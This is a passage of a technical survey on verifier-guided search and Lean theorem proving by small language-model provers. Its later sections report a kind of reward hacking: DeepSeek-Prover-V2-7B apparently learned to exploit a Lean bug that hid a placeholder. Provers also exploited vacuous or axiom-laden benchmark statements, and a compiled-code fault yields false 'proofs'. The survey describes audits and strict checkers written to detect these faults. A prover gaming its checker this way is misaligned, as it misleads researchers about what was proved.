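This can be derived from a single wrong candidate that scores below a share f of all wrong answers. Another candidate scores lower than it with probability $\psi(f)$, the sum of the probabilities that the other is wrong and lower or correct and lower. The first candidate wins if all N − 1 others score lower. Averaging the probability of this over f and multiplying by the expected number of wrong candidates, $(1-p)N$, gives the chance that a wrong one wins.

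For two candidates, the gain over a single attempt is $p(1-p)(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt is correct and AUC is the area under the verifier's ROC curve. AUC equals the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. With more candidates, the winner tends to have a higher score, so the left end of the curve matters more. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N approaches the same limit as rejection sampling as N grows. AUC, a common headline figure for verifiers, is therefore a good guide to the gain from searching two candidates but a poor one when there are a thousand.

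A pooled area can also overstate how useful the verifier is for search, because it rises when the verifier gives higher scores to easy problems, while a search only chooses among candidates for the same problem. In Iyengar's data on the 32-billion-parameter programming agent, the area was 0.79 across all candidates but 0.75 among candidates for the same problem.

Before the limit, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of candidates if the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. When the curve is concave, an answer with a higher score is always at least as likely to be correct as one with a lower score. Rejection sampling saves candidates because it can stop at the first high score, while best-of-N always draws all N. Dorner and colleagues claimed this advantage without any condition in their conference abstract,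 but restricted it to concave curves in the abstract of their August 2026 revision.

The condition matters because some verifiers give their highest scores to wrong answers. This makes the curve too flat at the left end, so a stricter threshold or a larger N can lower accuracy. Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong, more candidates can hurt best-of-N only if the curve is not concave.

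Best-of-N also lets the user fix the number of candidates in advance and generate them in parallel. On a processor where additional parallel attempts take almost no time, generating in parallel may matter more than a lower average number of candidates.

### Why early results do not predict late ones

A search that uses little compute sets a lenient threshold, so its accuracy depends on the upper-right part of the verifier's ROC curve, while a search that uses a lot of compute sets a strict threshold and depends on the lower-left part. The curve can have very different shapes at these two ends.

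Two imaginary verifiers applied to the opening case can both reject 90 per cent of wrong answers without losing any correct ones. Verifier A cannot distinguish the remaining wrong answers from correct ones, while verifier B can keep separating them until only one in a thousand of all wrong answers gets through. With either verifier, the accuracy of rejection sampling rises in a straight line to 17 per cent as the average number of candidates increases to about 8.5. Accuracy measured in this range therefore cannot show which verifier is better. Beyond it, accuracy stays at 17 per cent with A but continues along the same line with B, reaching 95 per cent at about 48 candidates.

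Dorner and colleagues prove in general that, whatever accuracies a user has observed up to some budget, some verifiers consistent with all of them lead to a final accuracy of zero and others to 100 per cent. If the accuracy curve is known to be concave, accuracy will not fall below its current level, but it could stay flat or rise to 100 per cent. They prove a similar result for best-of-N, in which the verifiers match the early accuracies as closely as one likes.

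Their experiments show the effect with real models. Qwen3 1.7B answered a question from GSM8K, and larger Qwen3 models scored its answers from 0 to 10. With best-of-N, accuracy was almost the same for every verifier up to three candidates, then diverged. On the full GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy when there were few candidates, but a noticeable gap opened as the number grew. A developer who compared the two on only a few candidates would have seen no reason to use the larger one.

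On individual questions, the formulas closely matched the simulated accuracies, but Dorner and colleagues used the same 1,000 answers to estimate each curve and to simulate the search. The match therefore confirms the mathematics but does not show whether a curve estimated on one set of answers predicts performance on another. The full-benchmark results are better evidence that the qualitative pattern holds. Rejection sampling beat best-of-N at low budgets on both GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and the difference disappeared at higher budgets.

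The same limit may apply to training. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning in which the verifier's verdict is the reward and a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best trained model produces the same distribution of answers as rejection sampling with that verifier. If training came close to this optimum, the model would learn to give the wrong answers that the verifier accepts as well as the correct ones.

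To know the ceiling in advance, a user has to measure the false acceptance rate directly, which takes a lot of labelled data when the model is weak. If a verifier rejects all of 300 independently drawn wrong answers to a problem, its false acceptance rate on that problem could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That uncertainty hardly matters for a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, but in the opening case, with a verifier that accepts every correct answer, the ceiling could be anywhere between 67 and 100 per cent.

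## Searching for proofs that the Lean checker accepts

A proof checker accepts almost no incorrect proofs, so a search that uses one as its verifier fails mainly when the model never writes a correct proof within its budget.

### What Lean checks

In this small Lean file, b is 9 more than a, the two add up to 39, and the theorem claims that b is 24:

```lean
theorem sides (a b : ℝ) (h1 : b = a + 9) (h2 : a + b = 39) :
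    b = 24 := by
  have h3 : a = 15 := by linarith
  rw [h1, h3]
  norm_num
```

The first two lines are the statement, which introduces two real numbers and two assumptions, h1 and h2, and ends with the claim. The next three lines are tactics, commands that each carry out a step of the proof. As Lean runs them, it keeps a proof state, which consists of the facts available so far and the goal still to prove.

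| After | Facts available | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| the statement | b = a + 9, a + b = 39 | b = 24 |
| `have` | the same, and a = 15 | b = 24 |
| `rw` | the same | 15 + 9 = 24 |
| `norm_num` | the same | none left |

The `have` line adds an intermediate fact, which `linarith` proves by linear arithmetic. The `rw` line rewrites the goal using h1 and the new fact, and `norm_num` evaluates the sum. If a model had written a = 14 instead, `linarith` would have failed, and Lean would have reported the line, the error and the proof state.

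Tactics are programs and may contain bugs. Soundness does not depend on the tactics, because each one has to produce an explicit proof in Lean's underlying logic, which the kernel then checks. A faulty tactic can fail to prove a true statement, but the kernel should reject any invalid step.

A file can compile without proving its theorem, because Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if it compiles without errors, contains no `sorry` and repeats the target statement word for word. The last rule stops a model from proving an easier theorem instead. Faults in the surrounding software have still occasionally let invalid proofs through.

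With selection accuracy close to 1, coverage is the success rate that a user gets, and lucky guesses are hardly possible. A single check is also fast. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.2 seconds once a Lean process has loaded the mathematical library, though loading it takes tens of seconds. The time adds up in training. Leang and colleagues found that checking two million proofs took too much computation, and some researchers use faster learned substitutes for Lean.

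### Whole proofs and single steps

In whole-proof sampling, the model writes an entire proof, usually after reasoning at length in ordinary language, and Lean checks the finished file. The attempts are independent and can run in parallel, but one wrong line makes an attempt fail.

Tree search checks the proof as it grows. Given the current proof state, the model proposes several next tactics. Lean runs each one, rejects those that cause an error and returns the new proof state for the rest. The search program then selects which state to extend. BFS-Prover (2025) uses best-first search, which always extends the state with the highest score, while DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search. Both are 7-billion-parameter models.

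Lean's check is less informative about a single step than about a finished proof. It can confirm that a tactic is legal, but not that it helps complete the proof. In the example above, a tactic that adds the true fact that a is less than 40 would be legal but useless. The search therefore has to estimate which state to extend, as in any tree search with an imperfect verifier. A bad estimate only wastes time, because the complete proof still has to pass the kernel.

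The usual benchmark is MiniF2F, whose test half contains 244 theorems. Most are at the level of school competitions, and some come from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 63.5 per cent of them and BFS-Prover 70.8 per cent. The budgets it lists work out to about 205,000 model calls per theorem for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and 2.5 million for BFS-Prover.

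DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B reaches 75.6 per cent on MiniF2F with 32 whole proofs per problem. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) started from the same base model as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, so most of the improvement must come from further training, which included proofs and reasoning written by a 671-billion-parameter prover. The comparison is rough, because Ren and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark and a call in a tree search may produce only one tactic. It is also not evidence that tree search would be worse with the same trained model. But it does explain why later small provers mostly write whole proofs, because a well-trained model needs only a few dozen to solve most of MiniF2F.

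### What more attempts buy

The table gives the shares of MiniF2F theorems that three families of models proved, as reported by Ren and colleagues; Lin, Tang and colleagues (*Goedel-Prover-V2*, 2025); and Leang and colleagues. All the models sampled whole proofs without repair.

| Model | 32 attempts | 1,024 attempts | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% (8,192) |
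| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 87.9% | 90.2% (8,192) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88.1% | 91.8% | 92.2% (8,192) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 86.1% | 88.1% | 89.8% (2,048) |
| Pythagoras-Prover-32B | 89.8% | 92.6% | 93.0% (2,048) |

The 8-billion-parameter Goedel model with 1,024 attempts and the 32-billion-parameter version with 32 attempts differ by only 0.2 percentage points, which is less than one theorem. If their proofs are about equally long, each attempt by the smaller model takes a quarter of the computation, so its 1,024 attempts take 8 times as much in total. The smaller model needs 2,048 attempts, and thus 16 times as much computation, to exceed the larger model's score, reaching 88.5 per cent.

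Even these factors may be too favourable to the small model. Baba and colleagues reran Goedel-Prover-V2-8B with stricter checks against invalid proofs and measured a success rate of 85.7 per cent at 512 attempts, compared with the 87.4 per cent reported by Lin and colleagues. Still, someone whose hardware cannot hold 64 gigabytes of weights may accept the small model's extra computation, especially if the machine can run many attempts in parallel with little slowdown.

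Extra search is a less efficient substitute for model size in the DeepSeek pair. The 7-billion-parameter model needs 8,192 attempts to come within half a point of the score the 671-billion-parameter model achieves with 32. This takes the small model roughly 30 times as much computation, after allowing for the average length of each model's output and for the large model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 37 billion parameters for any one token. Counting all the large model's parameters would put the ratio below three.

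Search does not reliably narrow the gap between a small model and a large one. As attempts increase from 1 to 8,192, the DeepSeek gap widens from 3.3 to 6.9 points. The Goedel gap shrinks from 3.5 points at 32 attempts to 2.0 at 8,192, mainly because the larger model has almost stopped improving.

Returns fall off quickly for all these models. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proves about 14 more of the 244 theorems with 8,192 attempts than with 32, for 256 times the work. On the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to coverage, each tenfold increase in attempts divides this model's shortfall by only about 1.2, compared with 3.5 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH. By Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, such a slow decline means that the model has almost no chance of proving many of the remaining theorems in any single attempt. When Leang and colleagues compared four provers of 4 to 32 billion parameters,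 all four solved 83 per cent of the theorems and none solved 22 of them, half of which came from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Repair from compiler errors

Lin and colleagues let their models revise a failed proof up to twice, using Lean's error messages. At 32 attempts, these revisions raise the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.6 to 86.7 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 88.1 to 90.4 per cent.

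But each attempt can now contain three full proofs, so 32 attempts can produce 96 proofs. Without repair, the smaller model scores 86.1 per cent with 64 proofs and 86.5 with 128, and the larger one scores 89.8 and 90.5. Two rounds of repair therefore gain little or nothing over writing the same number of new proofs.

A longer repair loop does better. With a longer context and up to five rounds of repair, the 32-billion-parameter model reached 92.7 per cent with 32 attempts, or at most 192 proofs. Without repair, it reached 91.0 per cent with 256 proofs and 92.2 per cent with 8,192. Accuracy fell markedly when Lin and colleagues withheld the error messages, which supports Emadi's distinction between feedback that adds information and a model's review of its own work.

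Repair also needs a reasonable draft to start from. Baba and colleagues sample 50 proofs, choose the one with the fewest Lean errors and revise it up to 50 times. They use Goedel-Prover-V2-8B as the prover and a second 8-billion-parameter model to sketch the argument in ordinary language. The first 50 proofs solve 84.4 per cent of MiniF2F, and the revisions raise this to 85.7 per cent. Without revision, the score levels off at around 80 attempts. When they start from a single draft or the best of ten, the system scores well below sampling new proofs alone, even after 100 revisions.

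A model's ability to use an error message depends partly on its training. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,000 pairs of failed and working proofs by breaking correct ones, for instance by swapping in a similar theorem or tactic. A general 4-billion-parameter model repaired 1.1 per cent of the broken test proofs in one try before training on these pairs and 27.4 per cent afterwards. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B repaired 26.8 per cent. The test proofs were broken in the same ways as the training proofs, which favours the trained model, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to fix than a single planted error.

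Leang and colleagues prefer new proofs to repair because a revision often inherits an early mistake in the argument. On the much harder PutnamBench, their 32-billion-parameter model proved 88 theorems with 1,024 new proofs per theorem, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 86 with 184 attempts and two rounds of repair. They call the computation roughly equal, but their estimate counts only attention to earlier text and omits the arithmetic with the model's weights that every new token requires. By their token counts, their model used about 19 million tokens per theorem and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B about 12 million. The two models were also trained differently, so the result does not settle whether new proofs or repair is the better method.

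The benefit of repair seems to depend on the kind of theorem. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 32 rounds of repair with 32 new proofs for 14 models, most of them far above 32 billion parameters. Repair solved 7.7 percentage points more theorems on a sample from MiniF2F and 1.4 points fewer on one from miniCTX, where each theorem comes with new definitions and lemmas. Each sample had only 50 theorems, so one theorem is worth 2 points. The figures for the two Goedel models are unreliable because their supposedly independent proofs did not vary, probably due to a fault in the temperature setting.

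### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Because Lean checks lemmas as reliably as whole theorems, a model can also search for a proof one lemma at a time. Suppose a proof needs six steps, and the model gets each right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A whole proof succeeds with probability $0.3^6$, so finding one takes about 1,370 attempts on average. If someone divides the theorem into three lemmas of two steps each, each lemma takes about 11 attempts, or 33 in all, plus the attempts needed to combine them. Lean certifies each lemma before the next stage relies on it, so the model never has to get all six steps right in a single attempt.

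Baba and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a proof has m steps and each succeeds with probability p, proving the theorem directly takes a number of attempts proportional to $p^{-m}$. If lemmas split the proof into parts, the number grows roughly as $p^{-s}$, where s is the number of steps in the longest part. The result assumes that the steps are independent and that the lemmas are enough to prove the theorem.

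Finding the right lemmas is hard in practice. When the system by Baba and colleagues proposed three lemmas for each unsolved theorem, it solved two more theorems using up to 160 further attempts, which raised its MiniF2F score from 85.7 to 86.5 per cent. Dividing the attempts between Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B helped more and brought the final score to 88.1 per cent.

The idea can work better with a stronger planner. Ren and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, outline each proof as a series of smaller claims, which a 7-billion-parameter prover then proved one by one. Over the course of training, the two models together solved 90.2 per cent of the validation half of MiniF2F, close to the 91.0 per cent solved by the 671-billion-parameter prover.

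### How much comes from training

Most of the recent progress in small provers has come from training. With 32 attempts per problem on MiniF2F, the 7-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-SFT scored 57.6 per cent in early 2025. Later that year, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 75.6 per cent and Goedel-Prover-V2-8B scored 84.6 per cent. Pythagoras-Prover-4B reached 86.1 per cent in June 2026 with about half the parameters. Giving Goedel-Prover-SFT 3,200 attempts instead of 32 raised its score only to 62.7 per cent.

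Developers train most of these models by expert iteration. The current model attempts a large set of theorems, and the developers keep the proofs that Lean accepts and train the next version on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards further proofs that pass. In effect, the developers carry out a large search once and train its successes into the model, so that users need fewer attempts. The model is also unlikely to learn wrong proofs from this training, because Lean accepts very few of them.

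Training can still help when some of the proofs would fail Lean. Leang and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 checked examples, and it scored 79.1 per cent with 32 attempts. They then trained it on proofs it had written for altered versions of the training statements, most of them unchecked. The score rose to 86.1 per cent, even though only 87.8 per cent of 2,000 randomly sampled proofs were valid. That 7-point gain, still with 32 attempts, is almost twice what the finished model gains when its attempts increase from 32 to 2,048.

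Larger models supplied much of the material. Lin and colleagues began with proofs from the 7- and 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek provers, and Leang and colleagues used Goedel-Prover-V2-32B to write the proofs in their checked set. The small provers' scores therefore partly reflect searches by larger models, which users of the small provers don't have to run themselves.

Training can also make later search less productive. Lin and colleagues saw single-attempt accuracy rise late in training while pass@32 fell, the same loss of variety that Yue and colleagues found in general reasoning models. Lin's group countered it by averaging the model's parameters with those from before the training stage. The right mixture raised pass@32, but giving more weight to the earlier model lowered single-attempt accuracy.

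### Theorems the small models never prove

The small provers look close to the best systems on MiniF2F but not on PutnamBench, whose problems come from the Putnam Competition, a difficult contest for North American undergraduates. PutnamBench has grown from 644 to 672 problems across versions.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 9 of 658 problems with 32 attempts, 10 with 128 and 11 with 1,024. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B proved 22 of 659 with 128 attempts, and 25 with the repair and lemmas of Baba and colleagues. Among open models with 32 billion parameters, Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 86 of 644 with repair, and Pythagoras-Prover proved 93 of 672, about 14 per cent, with 2,048 attempts. Pythagoras-Prover gained five problems when its attempts doubled from 1,024 to 2,048. At that rate, it would need almost 50 further doublings to prove half the set.

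Ganguly and colleagues report that their system, EasyProver, proves 669 of the 672 problems using Anthropic's Fable 5, a frontier model with no special training for the task. The figure is self-reported, but a separate Lean check had to accept each finished proof, with the theorem's statement fixed in advance. Lean could have verified a correct proof from Pythagoras-Prover just as well, so its 579 unsolved problems are almost entirely failures of generation, and a better verifier would help with practically none of them.

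Model size may not explain the whole gap. EasyProver divides the work of proving a theorem among agents. Each agent starts with an empty context, proves a lemma or tests an approach, and returns only the result. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. A 32-billion-parameter model might also gain from such a system, though it would have to choose useful lemmas and judge which approaches to continue. Fable 5's training data may also have included solutions to the Putnam problems, which date from 1962 to 2023. It is less likely to have included solutions to the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, all of which EasyProver also proved.

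Small provers also lose accuracy when the theorem statements change. Leang and colleagues built MiniF2F-ALF by altering each MiniF2F test theorem, for example by renaming variables, changing numbers or generalising the claim. For each theorem, they kept the two versions least similar to the original. Every model they tested did worse on the altered theorems. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B fell by 4.5 points to 83.6 per cent, Pythagoras-Prover-32B by 4.8 to 85.0 and Pythagoras-Prover-4B by 2.9 to 83.2.

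Some of the loss may reflect memorised theorems or proof patterns, but an altered theorem can also be harder than the original. It can also be false, and therefore unprovable, even if it compiles, since compiling shows only that a statement is well formed. The share of theorems that none of the four provers in the comparison could prove rose from 9.0 to 13.9 per cent, which fits any of these explanations. The Pythagoras models also had an advantage because they had trained on statements altered in much the same way.

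On the miniCTX theorems, which depend on definitions introduced just beforehand, the specialised provers that Klingner and colleagues tested, including both Goedel models, scored more than 20 points below the weakest general model. Klingner and colleagues suggest that training overfits these provers to competition problems, which come with little or no context. A high score on MiniF2F may therefore be a poor guide to how often a small prover will find proofs for someone formalising new mathematics.

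### Proofs about programs

Lean can also prove that a program meets a specification, a formal statement of what it should do. Such a proof covers every permitted input, unlike a test suite. Provers for this purpose use the same kinds of search. Goedel-Code-Prover (2026), for example, is trained to break a claim about a program into lemmas that the kernel can check.

Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver also proved or refuted all 189 tasks in VERINA, a set of small verified-programming problems, and 597 of 600 claims from NTP4VC, which come from industrial software verification. Because these benchmarks left almost no room for improvement, the team built a harder one called AEGIS. A model writes solutions to programming problems in Rust, a tool named Aeneas translates them into Lean, and another model writes claims about the translated programs. EasyProver then tries to prove or refute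 each claim.

These proofs involve many details that a mathematical description of an algorithm leaves out, such as a sum that exceeds the largest 32-bit integer or a loop that reads past the end of a list. The prover has to rule out every such failure even to show that a program always returns a result. With 30 minutes per claim, EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 claims (52.7 per cent). The rest are not necessarily failures of the prover, because AEGIS also produces claims that are meant to be false.

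The result comes from a frontier model, so it does not directly measure what a small one could do. It does suggest that generation is a severe limit in this field too, since even a system that solves almost all of PutnamBench left many claims unproved. The proofs also cover only the Lean translation of each program. Ganguly and colleagues checked that the translation behaves like the original Rust by running both on the same test inputs and comparing the outputs, so that part of the guarantee still depends on testing.

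## Proofs that Lean accepts but that do not prove the theorem

A successful result from Lean depends on the kernel, the software around it, and the formal statement of the theorem. The software turns the model's text into a form the kernel can read, prints warnings and errors, and uses them to decide whether to count the attempt as a success. In the false successes that Lean users and researchers have found with small provers, the kernel worked correctly, and the fault was in either the software or the statement.

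### The hidden gap in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs

In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 of 658 PutnamBench problems. They also reported, with surprise, that the 7-billion-parameter model, writing proofs without reasoning first, had solved 13 problems that the larger model had missed, for a total of 62. The smaller model's proofs often used two library functions about the sizes of sets, and the larger model's proofs never did. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill that the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

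The small model's scores were already odd because, with 1,024 attempts, it solved 23 PutnamBench problems without reasoning and 11 with it. Reasoning raised the larger model's score on the same benchmark from 16 to 49, and it also helped the small model on a set of undergraduate textbook theorems.

Within a day of the release, a user on the Lean community's Zulip chat noticed that both example proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove nothing. At the crucial step, each used a command that searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal. If the command can't finish the goal, it fills the gap with the same placeholder as `sorry` so that a person can keep working. In the version of Lean that DeepSeek used, which was about ten months old, certain proofs suppressed the usual warning about the placeholder and any later errors. The kernel had not accepted the theorem, and Lean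 had not added it to its proved results, but a program that checked only for error messages would have found none. Huajian Xin, a co-author who had since left the project, explained that the checker for the previous model relied on Lean's messages and that the new one probably did too.

Lean users showed that three proofs were invalid. Two were the appendix examples, both by the 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench. The third was among the 439 MiniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had published. It belonged to the validation half, so it did not affect the headline score on the test half. The other 438 passed the users' checks. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the investigation, strongly suspected that all the small model's proofs with the same two functions had the same defect, but he could not confirm it because DeepSeek had not released those proofs.

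In June, George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, used SafeVerify, a stricter checking program, to check the 49 proofs DeepSeek had submitted. All 49 passed. But when he compared them with the original problems, he found that two of the formal statements contained mistakes that made them much easier to prove. After DeepSeek received corrected versions, the count fell to 47 of 657.

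Ren and colleagues revised their paper that summer and acknowledged that the 7-billion-parameter model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. They also withdrew the invalid MiniF2F proof and lowered one of the larger model's validation scores from 18 out of 18 to 17. The lower score suggests that the larger model had written the invalid proof, although the revised paper still describes the trick as absent from that model's output.

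It is less clear how far the small model had learned to exploit the bug. Its training rewarded every proof that the checker accepted, so a single accidental success could have reinforced the behavior. Jason Rute, another participant in the discussion, objected that the search command could "prove" anything, so a model that had learned the trick should have used it far more often. Zhu at first thought it was a coincidence, but changed his mind when he found that the set-size functions, which were irrelevant to the problem, helped to suppress the warning.

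### Tree search with the same model

A later experiment measured how much the same weakness could distort a search. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) compared whole-proof sampling with Monte Carlo tree search, using the same trained model and the same number of complete proofs for both. The tree consists of plans in ordinary language. The model proposes the next step of a plan, scores it and writes complete Lean proofs that follow the plan. The search runs for four rounds and adds four proposals in each, so a budget of 32 proofs allows two per proposal.

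The reward for a proposal is its average score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, plus the share of its proofs that pass the Lean check. The search credits this reward to every earlier step of the plan as well. To choose where to go next, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}},$$

where $Q$ is the branch's average reward, $N$ is the number of visits to it and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the step above. The second term is the bonus for branches that the search has hardly tried. The model never sees Lean's error messages.

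With 256 attempts on MiniF2F, tree search raised the score of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B from 84.7 to 87.1 per cent and that of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B from 78.2 to 82.6 per cent, averaged over five runs. The gains on PutnamBench looked much larger until Vamshi and Yang checked which axioms each accepted proof depended on. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof, and the placeholder counts as one. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 659 PutnamBench problems, from a single run.

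| Method | Attempts | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Whole-proof sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Tree search still solved more problems after the audit, 25 against 10 at the larger budget, but it also produced more than twice as many invalid solutions. At 128 attempts, the audit removed almost the same share of solutions from both methods, so tree search seems to have found more invalid proofs mostly because it found more accepted proofs overall.

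These experiments used Lean 4.15.0. Users on the Zulip chat had found that the warning was missing only in versions up to 4.12.0, whereas *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of Lean benchmarks, dates the fix to 4.20.0. Part of the explanation may be that Vamshi and Yang's basic check scanned the proofs for the word `sorry`, which does not appear when another command inserts the placeholder. Upgrading Lean is therefore not enough if the program that runs it searches only for that word.

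### Whether heavier search finds more faults

Suppose a model cannot prove a certain theorem, but once in 10,000 attempts it writes an invalid proof that the checker accepts. The chance of at least one false success is 0.3 per cent with 32 attempts and 56 per cent with 8,192. The precision ceiling for this theorem is zero however rare the fault is, because every accepted proof is invalid. PutnamBench contains many theorems that small models cannot prove, so even a tiny false acceptance rate can account for much of a low score.

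The figures for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B fit this pattern. When whole-proof sampling went from 32 to 128 attempts, Lean accepted five more solutions, four of them invalid. For tree search, it accepted 17 more, eight of them invalid. These are small numbers from single runs, but they suggest that valid proofs became scarce sooner than invalid ones.

Tree search could also increase the number of invalid proofs, because one that passes the check earns its branch a reward, which draws later attempts towards the same branch. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the additional invalid proofs to the search procedure, but they accept that it could multiply such proofs in a model that already writes them.

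Some models produced no invalid proofs even with more attempts. The same audit found none by Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or by Kimina, a 7-billion-parameter prover, on any benchmark or at any budget. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B itself had none accepted on MiniF2F or on two sets of physics theorems. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that heavy search makes a fault more likely to show up if the model has some tendency to exploit it, and that this tendency varies greatly between models and kinds of problem. The audit would also miss a fault that does not affect the list of axioms.

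### A mismatch in Lean's compiled code

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which disclosed a different fault. Lean can run a computation by working through the logical definitions, which the kernel checks, or by running compiled machine code, which is much faster. Some proofs may use the result of the compiled code directly, and these rely on the compiler as well as the kernel.

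For one text-handling function, the two methods gave different results on an extreme input, so a proof could establish that the same text was both empty and not empty. Any statement follows from a contradiction, and Trail of Bits used this one to write a few lines that Lean displayed as a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it.

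The kernel was not at fault here either. Lean records the use of compiled code as an additional axiom, and that axiom appeared in the list for the false proof. Trail of Bits found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and did not report any prover exploiting it. But the bug had been in every stable release until then, so a prover with access to compiled code could have found it too.

### Faulty statements

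Checking a proof cannot correct a formal statement that expresses the wrong claim. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, also produced a machine-checkable certificate of the fault. Several versions contain the same problems, so the totals count some mistakes more than once.

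Most of the warnings concern arithmetic. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero also gives zero. The claim "if x − 3 = 0, then x = 3" is false for natural numbers because x = 1 also meets the condition. A translator who overlooks these conventions can turn a true theorem into an unprovable one.

Other mistakes make a theorem too easy to prove. A competition problem may ask for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which the two sides are equal, while the Lean version contains only the inequality. A theorem may also be vacuous, meaning that its assumptions contradict each other, so no case satisfies them and any conclusion follows. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such a contradiction in an early version of a problem from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. Ren and colleagues describe in their revised paper how their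 model exploited it.

A problem file can also declare a claim as an axiom, which a model can then cite as its proof. The checks flagged axioms 199 times, all in ProverBench, a benchmark of 325 problems that Ren and colleagues released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

Faults in a benchmark's statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 problems with certified faults that had made them unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B then solved three of the corrected problems, and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina model solved two. Many of the faulty statements in ProofNet, a set of textbook theorems, were too weak, and the provers scored lower when Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested them on a corrected version. The two effects can partly cancel out in a benchmark's average, so a plausible average does not show that the statements are sound.

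More attempts cannot correct for a weakened statement, because every proof of it establishes the wrong claim. Weakened statements are also easier to prove, so they should be more common among solved problems than in the benchmark as a whole. False statements stay among the unsolved problems. Joseph Myers pointed out in the Zulip discussion that a few false statements hardly affect a result of 49 out of 657, but they can make up much of what remains when provers solve 80 to 90 per cent of a benchmark.

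Finding these mistakes still takes human judgement. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 flagged 91 per cent of the mismatches between the original problem and the Lean version, but only about a quarter of its flags were correct. An unexpectedly easy proof can also indicate a mismatch. Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list of open questions. The proof was trivial and revealed that the Lean statement was weaker than the question Erdős had intended.

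### Auditing an accepted proof

Lean users have three main ways to check an accepted proof more strictly. The simplest is a command that lists the axioms the proof depends on. An ordinary proof depends on at most three standard axioms, so a placeholder or a result from compiled code appears as an extra one. Users must also check that the theorem exists. For the invalid DeepSeek proofs in the old version of Lean, the command returned a message that the theorem was unknown instead of a list of axioms. The command has also had a bug. Zhu found that in a 2025 version it could report no axioms for a theorem with a placeholder, although Lean printed an error at the same time. A checker should therefore also reject any file with errors.

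Another method is to use a program called lean4checker, which replays the finished file in a fresh kernel. The replay does not rely on the session that produced the proof, so it can expose tampering with Lean's internal records. But it checks only what the file contains. Zhu got no error from it for the invalid DeepSeek proofs because the theorem was missing from the compiled file.

SafeVerify closes this gap by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement. It replays both files, looks for the required theorem, checks that its compiled form matches the trusted copy and rejects non-standard axioms. It rejected the invalid MiniF2F proof because the required theorem was missing. It also catches a file that changes the meaning of a symbol before stating the theorem. One user redefined the square root to "prove" that √2 = 2, and SafeVerify reported that the statement did not match.

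The Lean community has since released comparator, which also restricts the permitted axioms and forbids proofs that rely on compiled code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend such strict checks in training as well as in evaluation, so that training never rewards an invalid proof. They warn that comparator does not cover every fault that can occur between the model's text and the reported score.

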